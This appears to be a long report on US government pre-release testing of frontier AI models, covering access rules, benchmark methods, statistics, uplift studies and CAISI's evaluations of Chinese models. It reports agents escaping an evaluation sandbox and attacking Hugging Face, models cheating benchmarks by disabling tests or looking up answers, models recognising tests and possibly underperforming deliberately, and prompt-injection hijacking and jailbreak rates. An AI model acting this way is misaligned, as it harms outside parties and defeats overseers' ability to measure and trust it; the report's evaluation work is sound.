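OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the model's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. This resembles the staged release described in the order, but OpenAI did not say whether the government helped to choose the testers. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards at length on 1 September and again two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026),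 but neither post mentions the government's review. The review may have led to changes, but there is no public evidence of any.

### Voluntary or required access

In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). Anthropic complied, but objected that the department had cited only a vague risk that someone could get around the safeguards. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern.

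Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI had rated Sol, the most capable of these models, below its highest category, Critical. The government's concern may therefore begin at a lower level of capability than Critical.

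A developer that has seen this happen to itself or a competitor will not feel entirely free to refuse a review. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was asked in September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, he replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have meant something other than testing, but a company could reasonably conclude that refusing a request would have bad consequences.

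Voluntary access has advantages. The government could start without waiting for Congress, and it can change the procedure as models change. Developers that want a good relationship with the government may also offer more than a law could easily demand, such as a version of the model without safeguards and engineers to explain how it works. A company under a legal duty might provide little more than the law requires.

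A voluntary system can miss the developer that most needs testing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Legislation could close the first gap by making testing mandatory. It would not by itself produce a good definition of a covered model or enough skilled evaluators, and it would not reach a foreign developer that publishes model weights abroad. Either system would also create a target for spies by collecting details of many companies' models.

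John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to the June restrictions because he fears that a few people will control a powerful "expressive technology" without accountability. His concern is a good reason not to give officials an open-ended power to block releases. It is a weaker objection to requiring a company to give them access for a fixed time, after which it may release the model.

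A narrow duty of that kind looks better than the present arrangement of voluntary rules backed by informal pressure. Every developer above a threshold would have the same obligation, and officials would have a deadline. Developers could still offer more under their agreements with CAISI. Bills in Congress would require some testing before release, but none had passed when the framework was due.

### What has to stay secret

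The NSA has good reason to keep its tests secret. If it published the questions, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, a cyber test on which Astra scored 100%, and built a second version from 20 newer vulnerabilities. The NSA's questions might also reveal flaws it knows about that nobody has fixed. A foreign government would learn from a published threshold roughly which abilities American officials find most dangerous, and a developer could tune a model to score just below that threshold.

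These reasons apply much less to the framework, which the government says is unclassified. The government could publish who may request a review, what kind of access evaluators get and how a company can dispute a decision without revealing any test questions. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that asked the White House to publish the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Secrecy also favours the three companies that reviewed the draft, since a smaller developer may not know the rules before it has a model to submit.

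Axios reported in September that the White House did not plan to publish any of the framework. It could remove any parts that contain commercial details or describe how agencies protect the models, and publish the rest. The Federation of American Scientists says that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so there is no outside expert to catch a mistake. CAISI used to publish reports on particular models, which provided some public evidence, but it had stopped by August, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

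The government could at least publish the name of each model it has reviewed, which agencies tested it and how many days they had. Publishing this after the model's release would give attackers almost no useful information. For Astra, it would show whether the evaluators had the model for a month or a few days.

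## Measuring what a model can do

An evaluator can give a model a limited number of tasks and count how many it completes. The government usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Much of an evaluator's work is justifying a broad conclusion from a small set of tasks.

NIST's main guidance is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on *automated benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that software applies to the answers. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version appears to be public. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the draft and adds advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation.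 Both documents roughly follow the order of an evaluator's work.

### Stating the claim and choosing tasks

An evaluator needs a specific claim to test, such as that a model working without human help can break into a server with a known flaw. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants evaluators to first write down what they are measuring and how they will use the result. The intended use affects nearly every later choice. An agency buying a model for its staff needs to know how well it works with ordinary settings, while an agency worried about attacks needs to know the most a determined attacker could get out of it.

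The tasks then have to measure the ability in the claim. Multiple-choice questions about hacking are easy to mark, but a model that answers them correctly may still fail on a real network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation encourages this mismatch, because evaluators tend to choose tasks that software can score. The tasks also need to be the right difficulty, because a benchmark can't rank frontier models if they all score close to 100% or all score close to zero.

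Public benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. One precaution is a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters in the benchmark's files. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) describes using one to check whether a model saw the test questions in training. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the files. Failure to reproduce it doesn't show that the model hasn't seen the questions, because someone may have copied them to another website without the string.

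In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI and many others had used to test how well models repair faults in real software. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined also had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model's score could therefore be too high because of leaked answers or too low because of faulty tests.

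### Elicitation and budget

*Elicitation* means the prompting, tools and computing budget an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. AI 800-2 calls it performance optimisation. If the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, the model fails because of problems that a competent attacker would quickly fix, and the evaluator reports it as safer than it is.

Evaluators therefore try different prompts and settings, but someone who tries 40 prompts on the same tasks and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into sets, with two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. Nobody should look at the final set until tuning is finished.

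This split leaves small benchmarks with few tasks in the final set. An evaluator who wants 50 tasks there needs around 200 altogether, and one who starts with 50 will have only 10 to 15. The network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to give every model the same prompt, which may suit one model better than another. For a security evaluation it usually makes more sense to optimise the prompt for each model, since an attacker would, and to score them all the same way. The evaluator should put similar effort into each model, or the ranking will partly reflect which one the staff knew best.

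The number of attempts also changes the result. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The 89% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can easily tell when an attack has worked, but the 20% is the relevant one for an office worker who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Either figure is of little use in a report that doesn't also give the number of attempts.

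Budgets are usually set in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. DCOD gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens per agent, which stops a model from beating other models simply by using more computing power. A fixed limit is reasonable for comparing models, but it may be far too low for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

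### A 32-step network attack

The clearest evidence on budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The steps depend on one another, so an agent has to remember what it has found and recover from dead ends. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 14 to 20 hours to complete it.

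*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the institute's results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In April 2026 the institute added results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The table gives the oldest model, the best of the seven, and Mythos Preview.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
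|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The second and third rows differ only in how many tokens the institute let Opus 4.6 use. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed more than a third of the steps the model could complete. Raising the token budget takes money but no skill, so too small a budget is probably the easiest form of weak elicitation to correct.

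Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can succeed. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so ten attempts are too few to tell how often it would. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. The results date from spring 2026, and developers have since released models with stronger cyber abilities.

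### Isolating the test

Internet access lets a model look up the answers to a test, but blocking it may prevent the model from installing software that any real attacker would use. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline. In cyber tests, it allows agents to install packages and visit approved sites, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

CAISI learned this partly from its own mistake. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which to use, and CAISI noticed the difference only when it read other evaluators' transcripts. Until then, its scores weren't directly comparable with theirs.

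Isolating a test also protects people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation non-profit METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents damaged a company that had nothing to do with the test, apparently while trying to do well on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that the incident renewed scrutiny of how evaluators run such tests.

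An evaluator can't fully avoid this danger by choosing harmless tasks, because a test of hacking has to reward hacking. Evaluators can reduce it by blocking outside connections at the network level, checking the block before each run, and watching the agents while they work. According to ExecutiveGov, the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA on control incidents also recommends confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

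### Running the test and reading the transcripts

Evaluators should first run a few tasks to check that the software works. A provider may serve a compressed copy of a model or give it a shorter context window, and a self-hosted copy may be misconfigured. Any of these can lower the score without producing an error message, but a quick comparison with the developer's published results can reveal a large discrepancy.

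Evaluators should keep every input, output and action from the full run, along with the model version and settings. These *transcripts* are tedious to read, but evaluators can't tell from a score alone whether a model failed a task, refused it or cheated.

In 2025, CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating, which its researchers Hamin and Edelman define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works. One kind of cheating is finding the answer, for example in an online walkthrough, and the other is fooling the scorer. On some coding tasks, models disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass.

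| Benchmark | What models did | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the specified flaw | At least 4.8% |

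The first three rates are too low to affect most comparisons, but the last could easily reverse the ranking of two models that score a few points apart. It also concerns the ability that matters most to a security agency, since crashing a server takes much less skill than exploiting a particular flaw in it. All the figures are lower bounds because CAISI can only count the cheating it found.

CAISI's instructions were partly to blame. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had not told models to use the specified flaw, so crashing the server was arguably a legitimate solution. It had also forbidden them to look up any information, though human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. CAISI rewrote the rules to let models download source code, require them to use the specified flaw, and warn that any other method would count as a failure.

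Evaluators can also use more technical remedies, such as deleting files that contain the solution, stopping the agent from editing its own tests, or adding checks hidden from the agent. Each one closes a known loophole, but a more capable model may find another, so someone has to keep reading transcripts.

Since nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, CAISI uses several AI models as reviewers and has people check what they flag. It deliberately made the early versions flag too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that no reviewer flagged. The reviewers had trouble telling clever legitimate answers from illegitimate ones, and giving them each task's intended solution helped a good deal.

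A harder problem arises when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model at telling the two apart, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models have improved a lot since then. The study shows that models could tell tests from real use, but not that they exploited this.

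Transcripts show that a model has recognised a test only if the model mentions it, and the International Network treats measuring unstated recognition as an open research question. For now, evaluators can make tests more realistic and report how often a model mentioned being tested. Recognition matters more for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of skill, because a model can't solve a hard problem just by recognising that it is being tested, though it could deliberately do badly.

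### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks ten times each and succeeds in 300 of the 500 runs, a score of 60%. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in such a score. Its usual formula for a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of independent observations. If the evaluator treats all 500 runs as independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points.

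But ten attempts at the same task aren't independent observations. In the extreme case, the model always solves 30 of the tasks and never solves the other 20. The repeats then add no information, so there are effectively only 50 observations, and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 6.9 points. A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the score, would run from 46% to 74%, whereas the evaluator who assumed independence would report 56% to 64%.

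The standard error of 6.9 points applies to a claim about the wider population of similar tasks, from which these 50 are a sample, so 2.2 points is too small for that claim. But 2.2 points is too large if the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on these 50 tasks. The standard error in the extreme case is then zero, because another ten runs of each task would produce exactly the same score.

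This distinction is central to NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistics that CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published in February 2026. In the report, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set and *generalised accuracy* is performance on the wider population. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully claim to have beaten a rival on a benchmark even if a buyer had little reason to expect better results on new tasks.

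Real models are usually between the extremes. Suppose the model always solves 20 tasks, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time. The score is still 60%, but the standard error is about 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.5 for generalised accuracy. Running each task 100 times would reduce the standard error for generalised accuracy only to 5.3 points. Using 200 tasks of the same mixture, ten times each, would reduce it to 2.7. An evaluator with money for more runs should generally spend it on more tasks.

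AI 800-3 also recommends a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the *generalised linear mixed model*, or GLMM. A simple version for this kind of data is:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ − bᵢ, with bᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

- i is the task and j is the AI model.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that model j solves task i on any one run.
- log is the natural logarithm, and the left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success. It is zero when the probability is 50% and rises as success becomes more likely.
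- θⱼ (theta) is the ability of model j.
- bᵢ is the difficulty of task i compared with the average task, so a positive value means a harder one.
- "~ Normal(0, σ²)" means that difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero, and σ (sigma) measures how widely they spread.

A statistical program finds the values of θ and σ that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as a fixed unknown number and task difficulties as random draws from a population of tasks. The second assumption lets the evaluator generalise to tasks outside the benchmark.

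A model with θ = 0.405 has a 60% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. If σ is 2, its chance is about 17% on a task one standard deviation harder and about 92% on a task one standard deviation easier. The program calculates generalised accuracy by averaging the success probability over the whole bell curve of task difficulty. The result here is about 56%, slightly below the 60% for an average task, because the relationship between log-odds and probability is curved.

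NIST tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. When the assumptions held, the GLMM gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. It also estimated how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, so human labels aren't a reliable way to build an "easy" and a "hard" set.

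The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. The simple formula above assumes that a task that is hard for one model is equally hard for the rest, which may be false if one developer trained heavily on chemistry. It also works badly for tasks that a model always or never solves, because the best-fitting σ then grows without limit. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, but no statistical method can check whether the 50 tasks resemble the real ones, and results for the wider population are only as relevant as the tasks chosen to represent it.

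A report should therefore give the score with its uncertainty and say which accuracy the score describes. It should also include the settings, the budget, the number of attempts and the method of checking transcripts. Under AI 800-2, the conclusion should stay within the original claim. If a model fails 50 cyber tasks, the evaluator can report that it failed those tasks at the budget tested, but shouldn't call it incapable of cyberattacks.

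### Uplift studies

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with the help they would otherwise have. The two can differ a lot, because a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to follow good advice. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on SP 2400-801, its November draft on measuring uplift.

An uplift study is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, then compare the results. The comparison group should have whatever help is normally available, such as an internet search. Otherwise, the measured uplift will include benefits that any library would provide. The right comparison also changes over time. Many people already have a capable chatbot, so a new model may provide a large uplift over a search engine but only a small one over last year's model.

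Choosing an outcome to measure is difficult when the real one is a weapon. Researchers can ask volunteers to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills, or ask experts to mark a written plan. Marking plans is much cheaper, but a convincing plan may fail when someone tries it in the laboratory. Harmless procedures are more realistic, but they may leave out the step that stops most would-be attackers.

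Small studies often can't detect an effect that would matter. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 35% with it, researchers need about 135 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 5% and 10%, they need about 430 in each. With 20 people per group and observed success rates of 20% and 35%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −12 to +42 percentage points. A headline that such a study "found no significant uplift" would be accurate but nearly useless without the interval, which shows how large an effect the study failed to rule out.

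A study that recruits hundreds of beginners, trains them in laboratory safety and pays them for weeks takes far longer than a benchmark, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Evaluators can use benchmarks to decide which models and subject areas justify a full study, but they need an occasional study to find out whether models with high benchmark scores provide greater uplift.

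### DualChem

CAISSI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, under a joint research agreement and published it on 28 October 2026. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as designing and making molecules. DualChem asks *dual-use* questions, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon, whereas older tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts chose the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

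Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error for a single model is at most about two points, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

The findings on safeguards are more worrying. Models often rated a question's severity differently from the experts, and they usually answered questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Identifying a risk apparently didn't affect whether the models answered. Refusing every dual-use question would also be wrong, because it would make the models useless to ordinary chemists.

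Sehwag said the project aimed to find out how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem can't measure that directly, because no novices take part in it. A model that is right two-thirds of the time could help an expert who recognises the wrong answers but mislead a beginner who doesn't. The score is a reasonable warning sign, but it would take an uplift study to establish how much the answers help someone in a laboratory.

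### Tests with unpublished data

Scale keeps the DualChem data private so that developers can't train on it. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely available ones. Scale sells evaluations, so it benefits if governments agree, but evidence from SWE-bench Verified supports him.

NIST has extended the idea to other subjects. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers have not seen. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme begins with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. An organisation can contribute a dataset and learn how leading models perform on it, or submit a model and learn how it compares with others. The results give organisations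 a reason to contribute data, which should help NIST keep adding new questions as old ones become too easy.

Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and OpenAI's audit found a great many errors even in a benchmark that had been public for years. NIST could publish a small sample of its questions and let independent experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there and the developer could keep a copy. Running the model on the government's computers would protect the questions, but the developer would have to trust the government with the model's weights. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing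 Agreements With 3 Companies*). A method that let neither side see the other's secrets would be particularly useful for classified questions. Until one exists, the main protection is a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or train on them.

### Testing for federal buyers

Most agencies that use a model want to know whether it will do their work properly every day, rather than whether it can attack a network. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that. In the earlier example, a model that always solves the same 30 tasks scores 60%, and so does a model that solves every task six times in ten. Staff can learn which jobs to give the first model, but they have to check everything the second one does.

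In NIST's statistical report, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but they were more consistent from one attempt to the next on individual table problems than on logic problems. Scholars at Princeton University made a similar point in their comments on AI 800-2, arguing that benchmark scores often don't match how AI agents perform in real use. They had tested 14 frontier models with 12 measures of reliability in more than 500 benchmark runs, and described their findings as preliminary.

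The planned work under CAISI's March 2026 agreement with GSA includes guidelines for testing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). CAISI will also help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. The workflow tests are probably the most valuable part, because a model's score on science questions is weak evidence of whether it can process a benefits claim.

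It is less clear what the tests will measure. GSA's draft contract clause from March would have let the government assess "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety and truthfulness, but the partnership announcement didn't say whether CAISI's work would cover such content. GSA did not reply when FedScoop asked how it currently evaluates models, what its scoring criteria would be and whether it would publish the results (*GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*).

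## Evaluating foreign models

CAISI tests Chinese models without help from their developers, who don't provide early copies, versions without refusals or engineers to explain odd results. But most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the centre can download them without asking, run them on its own servers and keep its test questions private.

CAISI usually has to wait until a foreign model is released to evaluate it. It finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release, and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after that model's release. By then the weights were public, so the results are useful mainly to people deciding whether to use the models or defending networks against them.

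The AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to assess how widely they are used, the state of international competition, and whether the models carry security flaws or foreign influence. A report on a Chinese model may therefore cover its price, adoption and political slant as well as its abilities.

### The evaluations of 2025

The table lists CAISI's reports up to July 2026. The first covers more than any later one, and the most recent one to cover political narratives dates from December 2025.

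| Chinese model | Date of report | American comparison models | Subjects besides capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Cost, hijacking, malicious requests, political narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Political narratives, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Cost |
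| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Chiefly GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Hijacking, malicious requests |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | 23 July 2026 | The American models strongest at cyber tasks | Refusal of cyber tasks |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first study, which used 19 benchmarks. The best DeepSeek model, V3.1, was not far behind American models on scientific knowledge questions but was much weaker at tasks that need many steps. It solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

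The widest gaps were in security. An attacker *hijacks* an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it abandons its user's task for the attacker's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of the relevant tests and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

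The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the absolute rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that, on one dataset, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, when R1 was released.

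Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, though it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had changed the questions since September, so these rates aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. After a month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

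### The evaluations of 2026

DeepSeek V4 Pro set another Chinese record for capability. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It matched the best American models at mathematics but scored only 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. In a reversal of the 2025 result, V4 Pro was cheaper than its American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

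CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested security again, and this time the Chinese model did much better. For each kind of task, the evaluators chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

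GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how the user worded the request. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

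The British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot released the model as a service and four days before the deadline for publishing its weights. The assessment is narrow because the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated two weeks earlier, had given that model 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points on this benchmark means little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws tested.

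The two institutes also ran The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged about 16 steps with the same budget of 100 million tokens, so the Chinese model was roughly five months behind on this exercise. The strongest American models had reached 28.5 steps by then.

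CAISI's latest assessment, of GLM-5.3, is dated 17 September, after the centre had reportedly stopped publishing reports on individual models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's finding that the model was more capable at cyber tasks than any earlier open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, also ran their own tests. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

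### How CAISI estimates a lag in months

CAISI borrows its method from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams of different difficulty. As in NIST's statistical guidance, the log-odds that a model solves a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fits this formula to results, in this case for 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then converts each model's ability to a points scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

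V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

To convert points to months, CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date, fits a straight line through them, and finds when American models were at the Chinese model's level. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and performed about as well as V4 Pro did in April 2026, which gives a lag of eight months. If GPT-5 would also score exactly 800, the American record rose by 460 points in those eight months, or about 58 a month. At that rate, the margin of 28 points either way that CAISI gives for V4 Pro's score equals about half a month.

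The choice of benchmarks makes a much bigger difference. V4 Pro scored slightly above Opus 4.6, a model about two months old, on the mathematics tests, and the two were nearly level on the science tests. Both models scored above 90% in mathematics, so that comparison may make V4 Pro look better than it is. V4 Pro was far behind Opus 4.6 on hacking challenges, abstract reasoning and PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with American models two months old. The developer's and evaluator's estimates differ by six months, mainly because they chose different tests.

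CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight. Mathematics has three benchmarks for V4 Pro, but cyber and abstract reasoning have only one each. V4 Pro did badly on those two tests, which together account for about two-fifths of the result. The cyber score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest. Equal weights are a sensible default, but a laboratory that wanted a model for physics would choose different weights and find a shorter lag.

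Two months later CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. China may have caught up a little. But the results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been weak, and this could account for some of the change. On PortBench, which no developer has seen, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, so the newer model showed no progress on that test.

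### Why other estimates differ

UK AISI measures only cyber ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test, which The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it was about seven months behind. The institute regards the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios and because a model can fail a long attack through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

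Two estimates for the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, differ more. NIST put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's own index of cyber benchmarks.

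| Estimate by | Chinese model | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | About 7 |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
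| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

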